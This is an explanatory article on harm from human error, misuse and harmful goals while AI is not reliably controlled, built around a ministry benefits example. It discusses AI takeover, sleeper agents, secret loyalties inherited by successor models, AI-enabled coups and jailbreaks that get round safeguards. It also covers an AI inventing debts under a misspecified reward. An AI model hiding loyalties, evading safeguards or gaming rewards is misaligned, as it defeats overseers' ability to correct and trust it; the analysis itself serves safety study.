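# Harm from human error, misuse and harmful goals while highly capable AI is not yet under reliable control

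## The claim and its terms

General-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) is software that learns from large amounts of data and can then do many kinds of work, such as writing text, programming computers or operating other software. Proponents of the claim hold that while AI is very capable and nobody can yet control it reliably, the people directing it would do serious harm with it. Their argument does not depend on AI escaping human control, which is the subject of much of the writing on its dangers. Some people would make mistakes, some would misuse AI, and others would be entitled to direct it but would have terrible goals.

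The word "would" in the claim means that serious harm is likely unless something changes. That is much harder to support than the claim that people *could* do serious harm with a powerful tool. The size of the harm matters too. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a paper that classifies the dangers of AI, separates harm to individuals from harm on the scale of a whole society, and counts individual harms as societal once they are widespread enough. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reserves "catastrophic" for harm that reaches roughly a tenth of the world's population. A government that wrongly ruins a few hundred thousand households has done societal harm, but far less than a catastrophe in this sense, so evidence that AI makes such ruin likely would not show that it makes catastrophe likely.

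### The transition period

Proponents think the danger lies in the period after AI becomes capable enough to cause grave harm and before it can be reliably controlled. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, compares this period to growing up. He fears that humanity will receive enormous power before its institutions are mature enough to handle it. He defines "powerful AI" as AI that outperforms a Nobel laureate in most fields, works alone on a task for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed.

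The transition period could start well before that, because a system only has to be good enough at one dangerous task, and there is no reason to expect AI to become capable of all of them at the same time. For some of these tasks, that point looks close or already past. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, found that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human oversight) could reliably finish some programming jobs that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. The report's evidence predates December 2025. It also found that the length of the tasks agents can manage was doubling about every seven months, so the half-hour figure cannot have stayed current for long.

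Biology is the field that worries Amodei most. He wrote that, without protections, models were probably nearing the point where someone with a science or engineering degree, but no special training in biology, could get through the whole process of making a biological weapon. His own company builds the models and did much of the measuring, so his claim calls for some caution. In April 2026 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a group of experts, also warned that better AI performance at tasks such as pathogen design is lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026).

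Reliable control, which would end the period, requires dependable ways to make an AI act as its legitimate overseers intend (control over behaviour) and to decide who can use it and for what (control over access). Authors often have only one of these in mind. Bengio and colleagues define control as "the ability to influence the behaviour of a system in a desired way". This doesn't specify whose desire counts, so a thief who copies a perfectly obedient model controls it by their definition. Amodei discusses the two problems in turn. He starts with systems that might act on their own, then supposes that this problem is solved and AI does what people want, and turns to terrorists and dictators.

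Control over access and control over behaviour can each exist without the other. A developer that lets only vetted staff use an erratic model controls access to it but not its behaviour. The developer of an open-weight model, whose numerical parameters anyone can download, gives up most control over access on release, because nobody can recall the copies. The transition period lasts until both kinds of control are dependable. They may not become dependable at the same time, and control that suffices for one generation of AI may not suffice for the next.

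### One ministry, three kinds of harm

For example, a finance ministry might use an AI to recover overpaid benefits. The AI would compare benefit claims with tax and bank records, work out what each household owes, send the letters and deduct the money from later payments.

Suppose first that an analyst writes a faulty rule that treats any deposit as monthly income. A woman who receives a single insurance payout of 1,500 euros appears to earn 18,000 a year, and the AI tells her to repay benefits she was entitled to. It does the same to 200,000 other households before a complaint reaches anyone senior. This is error, meaning harm that nobody intended and that people caused by mistaken instructions, settings, judgements or oversight. The manager who saw the number of debts triple and still signed the monthly figures also made an error.

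Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to harm others or to break the rules under which access was given. Suppose the rule is sound, but an official in the recovery unit uploads an opposition party's membership list and has the AI search years of those people's records for any discrepancy. That is misuse, even if some of the debts it finds are real. It would also be misuse if an outsider did this with a stolen password.

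Finally, suppose the minister wants a minority of the population left destitute. He has full authority over the system, the law lets him set the recovery rates, and he orders the AI to withhold every payment from households in the districts where the minority lives. Nobody has broken into the system or exceeded their permissions. The damage comes from a harmful goal, meaning an aim that is held by someone with recognised authority over an AI and would do grave harm if the AI carried it out.

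Neither a family that received one of these letters nor an investigator who had only a count of ruined households could tell whether the cause was a mistake, an official's grudge or a minister's policy. But each cause needs a different remedy. Testing the rule on a thousand old files would probably have revealed the mistake about insurance payouts. That test would not stop the official, but access logs and a compulsory second signature might. None of these measures would help much against the minister, who appoints the people who read the logs.

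Control over behaviour would make the minister's AI serve him better, so harmful goals are hard to reconcile with the idea that the danger ends when the transition does. A defender of the idea can fairly answer that deciding who may use an AI "and for what" includes legal limits on ministers, and that courts and legislatures need time to extend those limits to work that used to require thousands of clerks, some of whom might have refused. But this answer makes the end of the transition depend on politics as much as on engineering.

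The borders between the cases are also not sharp. If the ministry learns of the false debts in March and keeps collecting until December, it is no longer true that nobody intended the harm. Critch and Russell classify such conduct as a separate type, wilful indifference. In their illustration, employees of a technology company complain that nobody is checking whether its product benefits users, but the company never finds it convenient to change its profitable strategy.

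### Alignment, safeguards and takeover

Alignment is the degree to which an AI pursues the goals that a given person or group, called the alignment target, wants it to pursue. Bengio and colleagues note in their glossary that the intentions in question may belong to developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. Calling a system "aligned" is therefore incomplete without naming the target. An AI can do what its owner wants without doing good, and one perfectly aligned with a government minister could be disastrous for a minority. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, regard misaligned AI of roughly human generality as a catastrophic risk, but they also think that an aligned one would create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse by humans.

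Safeguards are measures that stop or detect harmful use. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, filter inputs and outputs, monitor activity and vet users. Amodei says Anthropic runs a separate program that looks for weapons-related biology in its models' output and blocks it. For some models, the program costs close to 5% of what it costs to run the model, and he worries that competitors will skip such a program to save money. Bengio and colleagues report that determined users sometimes get around safeguards by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. Safeguards mainly address misuse. They might catch the official's list of party members, but they are less likely to catch the analyst's faulty rule because it looks like ordinary work.

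AI takeover, the more familiar fear, means that AI systems seize control from humans in pursuit of their own goals. An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of power by one person or a small group using advanced AI. AI systems may play much the same role in both, but the aim of a coup is human, so the claim about human direction covers coups and not takeovers. If it were proved that no AI would ever act on a goal its operators did not give it, there would be no reason to fear a takeover, but the risks from human error, misuse and harmful goals would be unchanged.

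The two fears partly overlap. Bengio and colleagues name three requirements for humans to lose control of AI: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives the system access and opportunity. People supply the deployment, for instance when they let a system move money or run code without asking. People might also instruct an AI to undermine human control, out of malice or because they think less human control would be good. Bengio and colleagues are very uncertain how common such motives are.

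Human error can also produce misalignment. Suppose the ministry wants to recover money that people really owe, but trains its AI by rewarding it for any money recovered. The AI may learn to invent debts. Researchers call this goal misspecification, meaning that the goal developers give the system is an imperfect stand-in for the one they have in mind. One could equally well classify the outcome as human error or as misalignment, and the choice affects the count of incidents in each category.

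### How earlier authors sorted the risks

The distinction between accident and misuse is older than today's systems. Zwetsloot and Dafoe used the phrase "accidents, misuse and structure" in the title of a 2019 essay, which Critch and Russell cite. Critch and Russell thought most research on society-wide risk had concentrated on the misalignment of a single advanced system. To widen the view, they borrowed the fault tree from safety engineering, a method that sorts cases into branches that together cover every possibility. They sorted harms by whose actions lead to them, whether those actors are unified, and whether they act deliberately. Under this scheme, the ministry's false debts would count as an impact "worse than expected", since the intervention was well meant and went wrong. The official's case is closest to criminal weaponization. The minister's roughly fits state weaponization,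 although their discussion of that category is about war.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, sorted risks by cause instead. They distinguished malicious use (intentional), an AI race (structural), organizational risks (accidental) and rogue AIs (internal to the technology). Their accidents are disasters like Chernobyl and the space shuttle Challenger, which involved both complex machinery and a weak safety culture. The official and the minister both fall under malicious use, because the four categories don't separate people who break the rules from people who make them. Grey and Segerie don't separate them either, since their misuse category covers individuals, corporations and nation states. They treat accidents as a factor that makes every other risk more likely and more severe, rather than as a main category.

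Bengio and colleagues' 2026 categories are malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which are harms from widespread deployment across society and the economy. They say the three are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. The false debts fit these categories badly. Their glossary defines a malfunction as a failure to operate as the developer or user intended, but the ministry's software applied its rule exactly as written. The minister meets their definition of malicious use, but the topics under that heading are crime, manipulation, cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, none of which clearly covers his conduct. Mistakes and harmful goals among people lawfully in charge are therefore the parts of the claim that the standard schemes cover least clearly.

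### What could count as evidence

Nobody has yet lived through a whole transition period, so any case for or against the claim is indirect. Theory can set out the steps by which an obedient AI might still do great harm, and can expose the assumption on which the whole argument depends, but it cannot show how often those steps occur. Amodei's complaint about predictions of AI takeover, that clean-sounding stories easily end up being wrong, applies equally to stories about people who use AI to do harm.

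Historical cases involve real people with real power, and investigators have counted the harm. But none of these cases involve advanced AI, and the record is lopsided because disasters produce inquiries and archives while restraint often leaves few records. Near misses, events that could have become disasters but did not, need particular care because the same event can support both pessimism and optimism. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that in October 1962 the captain and the political officer of a Soviet submarine both agreed to fire a nuclear torpedo, but the flotilla's commander, who happened to be aboard, talked the captain out of it.

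Experiments can isolate what AI adds, usually by measuring uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with AI than with the other tools they already have. Researchers cannot ethically let an experiment produce a working weapon or ruin a minority group, so they study steps that could lead to such harm, with volunteers who mostly don't intend any.

Events involving deployed systems are the most direct evidence. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, keeps a database of AI incidents, and its records to the end of August 2026 include harm to rights, physical safety and economic assets, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*. Such counts are rough. Bengio and colleagues note that people and institutions often hesitate to report AI-driven fraud out of embarrassment, so the totals may be too low, while growing press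 attention could make a rise look steeper than it is. These events also involve the AI available at the time, while the claim concerns systems that may be far more capable.

Forecasters try to estimate the probability of this harm, but they have no series of past transition periods to check their estimates against. Forecasters with very different views about error, misuse and harmful goals can also arrive at the same figure. A forecast is most useful when the forecaster shows which assumption the number depends on most.

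## Theory: why an AI that obeys can still do great harm

The finance minister who wants to leave a minority destitute would get further with an AI that obeys him than with one that doesn't. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung apply the same reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that outdoes humans in virtually every kind of thinking. Much of the fear of AI takeover comes from the idea that an AGI with its own goals could overpower humanity, and alignment is the usual remedy. But an AGI strong enough to do that could also do it on behalf of a person it obeyed.

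Two philosophers had raised the problem earlier. Simon Friederich argued in 2023 that a completely aligned AGI, by definition, tries to do whatever its operators want. A group with a monopoly on such systems might therefore have more power than any existing technology gives. Yum (2024), in *Language Agents and Malevolent Design*, focused on how easy alignment might become. A method that lets a careful laboratory give an AI goals of the laboratory's choosing would let a terrorist group do the same.

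### From obedience to domination

The argument has five steps:

1. An AI is aligned with a target group, A, to the degree that its goals match A's goals.
2. Nothing in that match gives weight to anyone outside A, so it sets no limit on how badly they may fare.
3. An AGI would be powerful enough to dominate humanity.
4. A, or a member of A who can direct the AGI, could therefore use it to dominate everyone else.
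5. Plausibly, nobody can be trusted with that much power.

Anyone who believes that a misaligned AGI could take over already accepts the assumption about power. Without that assumption, there is less reason to fear either danger, but smaller harms don't depend on it. An AI that could never dominate humanity could still ruin the households in a few districts if it obeyed the minister and gave no weight to the people living there.

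Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also hold that every subset of A could use the AGI for its own benefit, but this step is weaker. It doesn't follow from alignment with A as a whole, since an AI that pursued the common aims of a parliament would have no reason to help one member arrest the rest. The claim holds for individuals only if the AI takes instructions from each of them separately, as today's commercial systems do.

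The last step of the argument goes from "could" to "would", and its defenders offer little evidence for it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung simply call it plausible. Friederich expects abuse eventually, because power may corrupt operators who begin by fighting poverty, or others may replace them. A small yearly chance of abuse does add up, but only if nobody divides or dismantles the power in the meantime. It may also add up slowly, so his argument supports a prediction about the long run better than one about a transition that might last a decade. Friederich's own view is bleaker than the claim that the danger is greatest in a transition period. He thinks the risk of takeover would fade once people knew how to build AI that obeys, but the risk of abuse would last as long as such AI existed.

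### Who belongs to the target

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung concede that the argument does not hold by definition alone. If A contains every moral patient, meaning every being whose interests count morally, the AI ignores nobody's claims. Whether alignment leads to misuse therefore depends on which targets people choose and whether those targets stay in place.

Even an AI aligned with everyone would have to weigh people's goals against each other when they conflict. If it followed the majority, the families in the minister's districts might fare no better. There is also little reason to expect developers to align AI with everyone. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that companies have an incentive to align AI with paying users, and that companies and nations have an incentive to favour themselves. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk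 of an AI Race*, likewise think that states and leaders will probably demand AI that serves their own interests. Even if a developer did align an AI with everyone, somebody else might retrain it. These are all predictions about how people will behave, so Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung ask how far alignment and misuse trade off in practice instead of treating the conflict as a matter of logic.

### How people could misuse an AI that nobody fully controls

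The claim about the transition period seems contradictory. Misuse requires an AI that does what the misuser wants, but nobody can yet make AI behave reliably in that period. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that catastrophic misuse of an AGI with no alignment at all would be extremely hard, perhaps often practically impossible. A dictator can't run a police state with an AI that doesn't follow his orders. On this view, unreliable control should protect people from misuse.

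Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish full alignment from partial alignment, in which an AI's goals match human goals less faithfully. Partial alignment could turn out well if it prevented a takeover but left the AI to obey too unreliably for catastrophic misuse. But a partially aligned AI might also remain liable to turn on its makers and still obey often enough for someone to misuse it once, which could be catastrophic if the AI were very powerful.

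Single acts matter because misuse often requires less reliability than safe use. An AI that follows instructions nine times out of ten is useless to an engineer who needs it to run a dam every day. But it is good enough for a criminal who has it attempt a thousand break-ins, because one success can be profitable and the criminal may not care what the failures do to bystanders.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish between static and dynamic alignment, which matters for longer schemes. A statically aligned AI shares a person's current goals but may not follow when those goals change. A dynamically aligned AI adapts to the changes, for instance because its underlying goal is to do whatever the person currently wants. A ruler who turns on one ally after another needs dynamic alignment, because his aims change along the way and a statically aligned AI might stop cooperating halfway. A statically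 aligned AI that held to a minister's original goals would obstruct him if he turned cruel, but it would also obstruct a successor who wanted to repair the damage.

Unreliable behaviour gives some protection, mainly against harms that need long and flexible obedience, and much less against harms that need only one success. It gives none when control over access fails. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung worry about an AGI that follows instructions well enough to carry out a plan but doesn't robustly resist instructions from the wrong person. Human error also becomes more likely as the AI's behaviour becomes less predictable. These overlaps give some support to *Reframing AGI Threat Models* (Ngo, 2024), which proposed to AI safety researchers that they stop distinguishing misuse from misalignment. A partly aligned AI that carried out a criminal's order and then went further than he intended would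 be a case of both.

### Alignment techniques that may help the wrong people

If misuse requires some degree of alignment, research that improves alignment might make misuse easier. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think several current techniques probably do. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the first model to score well on those predictions. Constitutional AI replaces most of the human judges with a language model. Companies use both methods to make models helpful, honest and harmless. Training for harmlessness works against misuse, but helpfulness and honesty are as useful to people who want to cause harm as to anyone else. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that a model that had not been trained this way would be much less dangerous in the first place. The paper that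 introduced constitutional AI also warned that the method made it "easier to train pernicious systems".

In representation engineering, researchers identify the pattern of activity inside a model that corresponds to a trait such as honesty, then insert that pattern to strengthen the trait. The same procedure can make a model less honest. Corrigibility, a common aim in AI safety, means that people can correct an AI after they have built it. Whoever controls the AI can then also repurpose it.

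How much a technique adds to the danger depends on who can apply it. Anyone who can type a request can attempt a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's training. Retraining a model with feedback requires at least fine-tuning access, which some companies sell. Representation engineering requires access to the model's internal activity, which only the developer has unless the weights leak or the developer publishes them. Once the developer publishes the weights, anyone can use all these methods, and a small amount of further training can undo the original safety training.

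Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung make an exception for research on robustness, which tries to keep an AI's behaviour stable under strange or hostile inputs without giving anyone finer control over its goals. They see no direct path from this work to a misuse catastrophe. They also admit that they examined only a few techniques and that the matter is speculative. Their evidence comes mostly from language models, and AGI might respond to the same techniques differently.

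Yum's version of the argument is more sweeping and concerns language agents, which are AI systems that store their goals, beliefs and plans as sentences in ordinary language. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had proposed such agents as a way to make alignment easier, because people can state a goal in plain words and read the AI's plans. Yum accepts this but argues that language agents would also make it easier to align AI with intentions that are likely to lead to harm. People will then be more likely to build harmful AI, since armies, governments and criminals all have strong incentives to do so. Yum concludes that the strategy would probably do humanity more harm than good. He deliberately words the argument to cover more than malice, including teenagers making mischief, people who give an AI reckless orders while drunk, and a well-meaning supporter who builds an AI for a political party without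 realising that its leaders are malicious.

Kirk-Giannini, in *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, shares the worry about malicious use but rejects the conclusion that alignment research is harmful on balance. He argues that judging an alignment method requires comparing a world that adopts it with one in which AI advances without it. Surveillance, for example, will improve with computer vision whether or not anyone solves alignment, so Yum can't blame alignment research for it. Yum's list of bad outcomes also omits catastrophe from misaligned AI, which the method was supposed to prevent. These are good objections, but they don't refute Yum's more modest point that people with harmful intentions benefit from obedient AI. The claim about human direction depends only on that point.

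### Skill for people who had only the motive

Amodei also worries about people who are in no position to dominate humanity but would like to kill as many others as they can. Mass killing requires both ability and motive, and he suspects that the two are negatively correlated. A person who could release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a disciplined character and a promising career to lose. The exceptions he gives include the mathematician Theodore Kaczynski, who sent bombs and evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years; the biodefence researcher Bruce Ivins, who seems to have been behind the anthrax attacks of 2001; and the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people with nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. None used a contagious agent, and Amodei thinks this is because they lacked the ability.

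AI could break the correlation by giving an unstable loner the skills of a virologist. Amodei imagines the AI coaching such a user for weeks or months and helping fix whatever goes wrong, much as technical support would. The AI does exactly what its user asks, so aligning it better with users would make things worse. Only restricting access or having the AI refuse would help.

The negative correlation is a reasonable guess, but a handful of famous cases can't establish it, and uplift trials are needed to test whether AI supplies the missing skill. Amodei thinks the best objection is that violent people may not want to use biology even if they have the means. An attacker might well infect himself and couldn't easily choose his victims, and the work doesn't suit the military fantasies that attract many killers. Most disturbed people may also lack the patience for a project that takes months.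 Amodei would bet against an attack happening as soon as many people become able to carry one out. But he thinks these obstacles offer little protection, because motives change and ideological terrorists can be very patient, as the 9/11 hijackers were. The seriousness of the danger therefore depends on how many people, out of millions of users, would try over several years.

### Good intentions in unfamiliar conditions

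Harm from AI doesn't require bad intentions, as with the analyst who mistook an insurance payout for monthly income. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* (2024) lists reckless deployment without adequate safeguards among the ways humanity could suffer catastrophe even after solving alignment.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, has offered a general reason to expect such mistakes. Machine-learning systems often fail in situations unlike those they were trained on. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, Dai sees no reason why human values shouldn't have similar weaknesses, which he calls "human safety problems". In a passage reproduced on the wiki page *Human safety problem*, he compares a person to a badly designed AI that has passed its tests only on "a very narrow distribution of inputs". Many people show good judgement when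 a decision affects a few dozen others, colleagues can object and there is time to sleep on it, but hardly anyone has had to decide within hours on a plan that affects a whole continent.

Dai also worries that an aligned AI might unintentionally corrupt people's values by presenting them with options and arguments that nothing has prepared them for. In one of his examples, a player discovers that a computer game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem to be sentient. The player must then decide whether it is acceptable to shut the game down, and whether it matters if the game is saved first or if other copies are running elsewhere. Intuition is not a dependable guide to these questions, and leaving every copy running could waste enormous resources.

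One critic replied to Dai that instinct is the safeguard, since a man whose theory of society implies that he should exterminate a class of people may still feel in his gut that it is wrong. Dai answered that gut feelings also formed in a narrow range of circumstances, and he came to think that instinct and reflection should check each other. His argument gives a reason to expect errors but does not show how frequent or serious they would be, and he has asked for empirical work on the size of the problem.

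Institutions normally correct for human error by learning from it, which takes time. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) uses commercial aviation as an example. Only about one flight in 16 million now has a fatal accident, but the death rate per passenger-kilometre took 50 years to fall roughly a hundredfold, even though the industry had a strong interest in safety. AI develops faster than institutions adapt, so they may not have 50 years to learn. Aviation was also able to learn from its crashes because no single crash killed more than a tiny fraction of the people who flew. The comparison is therefore a reason for optimism about frequent, limited errors like the ministry's false debts, but not about an error so large that nobody could learn from it afterwards.

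AI might itself prevent mistakes. A competent AI adviser could have asked the analyst why he had counted a single deposit twelve times. Rendall and colleagues note that AGI might be less prone than human leaders to the emotions and misperceptions that can lead to war. But they are wary of relying on this, because AI advances unevenly and may miss things that people grasp intuitively. They cite the strategist Kenneth Payne, who argues that in the Cuban missile crisis an AI programmed to assume rational opponents might have made mistakes that American and Soviet officials avoided. People under pressure may also trust an AI's judgement too much. And advice only helps people who want to avoid the harm, whereas the minister would be pleased to hear that his policy would leave thousands of families destitute.

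### Competition and haste

Competition leaves less time for care. Suppose two companies could each spend six months testing a new model before release, and both would be better off if both tested than if neither did. Releasing early wins customers from a rival that is still testing, and avoids losing them to a rival that also releases early. Each company therefore gains by skipping the tests whatever the other does, so neither tests. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma, and Amodei's worry that competitors will save money on filters has the same structure. He thinks that one company acting voluntarily can't solve the problem and that it may need legislation.

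Fear can drive states to race to build AI, as profit drives companies. Rendall and colleagues argue that competition between the United States and China to build AGI first would risk a race to the bottom on safety practices and regulation. Yum adds that a perceived need for self-defence is enough to lead even a government that isn't malevolent to build dangerous AI. Rendall and colleagues also warn that governments and companies might become careless if AGI appeared to be well aligned, much as decades without nuclear war have led states to behave as if deterrence could never fail.

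Competition does not always have this effect. Airlines compete fiercely, and flying is extremely safe. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung acknowledge that AI companies also have reasons to prevent misuse, including bad publicity, legal liability and possible strict regulation. The important difference may be that an airline that cuts corners endangers its own customers, who can choose another airline. If someone uses an AI model to make a weapon, most of the victims will have no dealings with the company that built the model, and their deaths will cost it little unless the law makes it pay. It is also not settled that states are racing, since Rendall and colleagues do not think that China yet appears determined to race to superintelligence.

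### An AI that refuses

Developers don't have to build AI that does whatever it is told. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung observe that GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, resisted giving answers it had learned to treat as harmful, even when its designers asked for them. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a published constitution that sets out how they should behave. According to Amodei, the constitution consists mostly of broad principles but contains a few absolute prohibitions, including one on helping with biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. The version published in January 2026 also tells Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks.

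Such a rule could guard against harmful goals, which access logs and second signatures do little to stop. An AI that refused harmful orders would restore part of the obstacle that reluctant clerks used to present.

Some experimental evidence suggests that training of this kind can reduce misuse and misalignment together, so developers may not always have to trade one danger for the other. In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) trained small add-ons for language models on stories and conversations that illustrated Claude's constitution. With the add-ons, the models gave in to fewer jailbreaks and behaved better in tests for misalignment, though they also refused more harmless requests. But the models were small, the situations were artificial, and whoever runs the model decides how strongly the add-on acts.

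The last point applies to refusals in general, because they depend on whoever trains the model. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider reliance on the designers' good will unstable, since a government or a dictator could coerce the designers into retraining the system. If a commercial AI refused a minister's orders, he could have his staff train the refusals out of an open-weight model instead. A published constitution restrains a company's model for as long as the people who control the company want it to.

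An AGI might defend its own principles. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect that one with a firm goal of resisting misuse would mostly succeed because of its superhuman abilities. Friederich would go further and build AGI that isn't aligned with any operator, as a shared project of many generations, designed so that no individual could capture it. But an AI that nobody can redirect towards evil also can't be corrected if its makers got its values wrong, which brings back the fear of takeover.

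Less powerful systems pose a milder form of the same problem. The minister acts within the law when he sets the recovery rates, so an AI that refuses only unlawful orders will help him. An AI that also refuses lawful orders it judges illegitimate could block a minister whose policy is harsh but defensible, which would give the company that wrote the AI's principles a veto over an elected government.

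## Theory: how a small group could use AI to take power

The minister's clerks could refuse to carry out his orders. Anyone who wants to rule a country faces the same obstacle, because even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to run the state and workers to keep the economy going. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, examines what would happen if AI could do all of this work.

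Refusal to cooperate has mattered in the past. In the "Saturday Night Massacre" of 1973, the American attorney general resigned rather than dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating President Nixon. Another official did dismiss the prosecutor, so a refusal doesn't always stop an order, but it can delay it and make it more public. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (Filan, 2025), an interview about the report, Davidson described a military regime in Ghana that became so unpopular that it gave up power. People no longer wanted to cooperate, and the country could not function well without them.

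The report, published in April 2025, concerns AI far more capable than the systems that existed then. Davidson and colleagues assume that AI outperforms top human experts in the fields that matter most for seizing power, such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. They also assume that it can control robots good enough to replace soldiers and labourers. They explain how someone could stage a coup with such AI but make no claim about how many people would try. They add that a plotter might start with much more modest ambitions.

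### Staff who answer to one leader

A leader has to win and keep the loyalty of human staff, but developers could train an AI workforce to obey one person from the start. Davidson and colleagues call this singular loyalty, and they worry about it most in armed forces. In one of their scenarios, a government buys robot soldiers as tensions with a rival power rise. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots obey him. The developers train them to follow both the law and his orders but never settle which comes first, so in some circumstances the robots will carry out an illegal order.

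This scenario doesn't require anyone to be planning a coup when the military adopts robots. Military AI in early 2025 followed instructions, and its human operators were responsible for making sure those instructions were legal. If robots replace the operators and also just follow instructions, this check disappears without anyone deciding to remove it. Davidson told Filan that current American law might permit such robots, though he thinks they would violate the Constitution's intent to limit the president's control over the army.

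Davidson and colleagues expect the public, lawyers and officials to scrutinise military AI closely, which could make such a takeover harder. They also point out that leaders sometimes limit their own power, as George Washington did when he declined to seek a third term. But a head of state has real authority over the army, and in a war people may care more about speed than about a risk that sounds theoretical. Someone would also have to decide in advance which orders to train the robots to refuse, and it is hard to specify what an AI should do when a president and a court disagree about the law.

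### Loyalties that pass from one AI to the next

Someone who could not get away with making AI systems openly loyal to him might try to make them secretly loyal. Suppose AI systems have replaced most of the researchers at a leading AI company, and the chief executive orders them to give the next model a hidden goal of serving him. That model behaves normally in tests, helps to design its successor and passes the goal on. Several generations later, a defence contractor uses a descendant of the model to write software for drones. The army then buys drones that will change sides when the chief executive tells them to. Careful inspection when the army buys the drones might come too late, because the company's AI would already have put a great deal of work into helping them pass.

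Researchers have built simple versions of such systems. Davidson and colleagues cite "sleeper agents", experimental models that hide their true goals until they can act on them. But they describe the deception that developers could train into AI in 2025 as basic and easy to discover. They distinguish a secret loyalty from a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave on a few rare inputs. A secretly loyal AI would have to pursue someone's interests in situations nobody had planned for, which is much harder to achieve.

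Davidson told Filan that this makes the task technically harder for a company than for a president, who can openly demand loyal AI and claim to be entitled to it. The company would have to remove the evidence from its training records and hope that no employee ran a test that revealed the hidden loyalty. Even then, someone might examine a stored copy of the model with better methods five years later. Davidson also expects an army to use hundreds of different AI systems rather than copies of a single model, and the contractors who build them may have people or other AIs reviewing the designs.

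Filan also argued that a chief executive who builds a secretly loyal AI has shown that an AI can hide its goals, so he should wonder whether it is really loyal to him. Even a one in twenty chance of handing the world to a disloyal AI might deter someone whose life is already comfortable. Davidson replied that the company could have much better tests than any outsider, and that companies will probably deploy AI widely despite some risk that it is disloyal. But he conceded that a plotter would need to deploy the AI faster than competitors deploy theirs, so fear of misalignment might hold some plotters back.

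Davidson and colleagues also think that people are less likely to stage a coup with AI that is obviously misaligned. If the AI only seemed reliable, the coup might succeed until the AI turned on the new ruler.

### Exclusive access to the strongest systems

Singular and secret loyalties are most useful to a plotter once governments and armies use AI widely. Exclusive access to the strongest systems could help even earlier, because the plotter could have them design weapons, plan a political campaign or break into military computers. Opponents could use AI to resist if theirs were equally good, but Davidson and colleagues expect access to narrow because fewer companies will be able to compete and fewer people inside each company will be able to use its best models.

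They estimate that the cost of developing the most advanced models is growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Automated research could then turn a short lead into a long one. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI takes over all AI research, better software alone would produce roughly as much progress as the previous three years did. In that case, a company four months ahead would have an advantage comparable to ChatGPT's over GPT-2, a far weaker model from about three years earlier. The human researchers who need the best models for their work would no longer have jobs, and executives could cite security as a reason to keep those models to themselves.

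Trends so far give some reason to doubt that the number of leading developers will shrink. In a dataset of the models that cost the most to train, Davidson and colleagues count four groups of developers between 2000 and 2020 and more than twenty since. The computing power needed to reach a given level of performance also falls by a factor of about three each year, so less wealthy developers can often match a leading model one or two years later. Davidson and colleagues consider these trends weaker than the forces for concentration. Their argument depends heavily on whether the leader advances faster than its rivals.

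Filan also pointed out that armies depend on arms manufacturers for weapons, yet the manufacturers don't use those weapons to seize power. Davidson knew of no case where one had. He thought this was because weapons need soldiers to operate them, the army trains soldiers to respect the law, and several manufacturers would have to conspire. Robots could remove the need for soldiers, and a company with far better AI than anyone else might not need partners.

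### How many AI workers could one company run?

Davidson and colleagues estimate how many human-equivalent AI workers the largest AI company could run by 2030. They divide the company's projected computing power by that of a human brain, both measured in floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic) per second.

For the company, they rely on a projection by the research institute Epoch AI. It would own the equivalent of 100 million H100s, a powerful AI chip made by Nvidia. Each can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the company would use about 40% of that capacity:

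10⁸ chips × 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 0.4 = 8 × 10²², or roughly 10²³ operations per second.

Estimates for the brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, so the company could run between a million (10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷) and 10 billion (10²³ ÷ 10¹³) AI workers. AI can also work all 8,760 hours of the year, while the average American works about 1,800. This raises the range to the equivalent of between 5 million and 50 billion full-time workers.

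The result depends most on the assumption that AI will get as much useful thought out of each operation as a brain does. Estimates of the brain's computing power suggest how much hardware might be enough for human-level thinking, but not whether anyone will know how to write such efficient software by 2030. The calculation also assumes that Epoch AI's projection is right and that the company uses all its chips to run these workers, leaving none for training new models. The ten-thousandfold gap between the lowest and highest results comes entirely from uncertainty about the brain's computing power. Davidson and colleagues favour the upper end, partly because they think recent progress suggests that human-level thinking needs relatively few operations.

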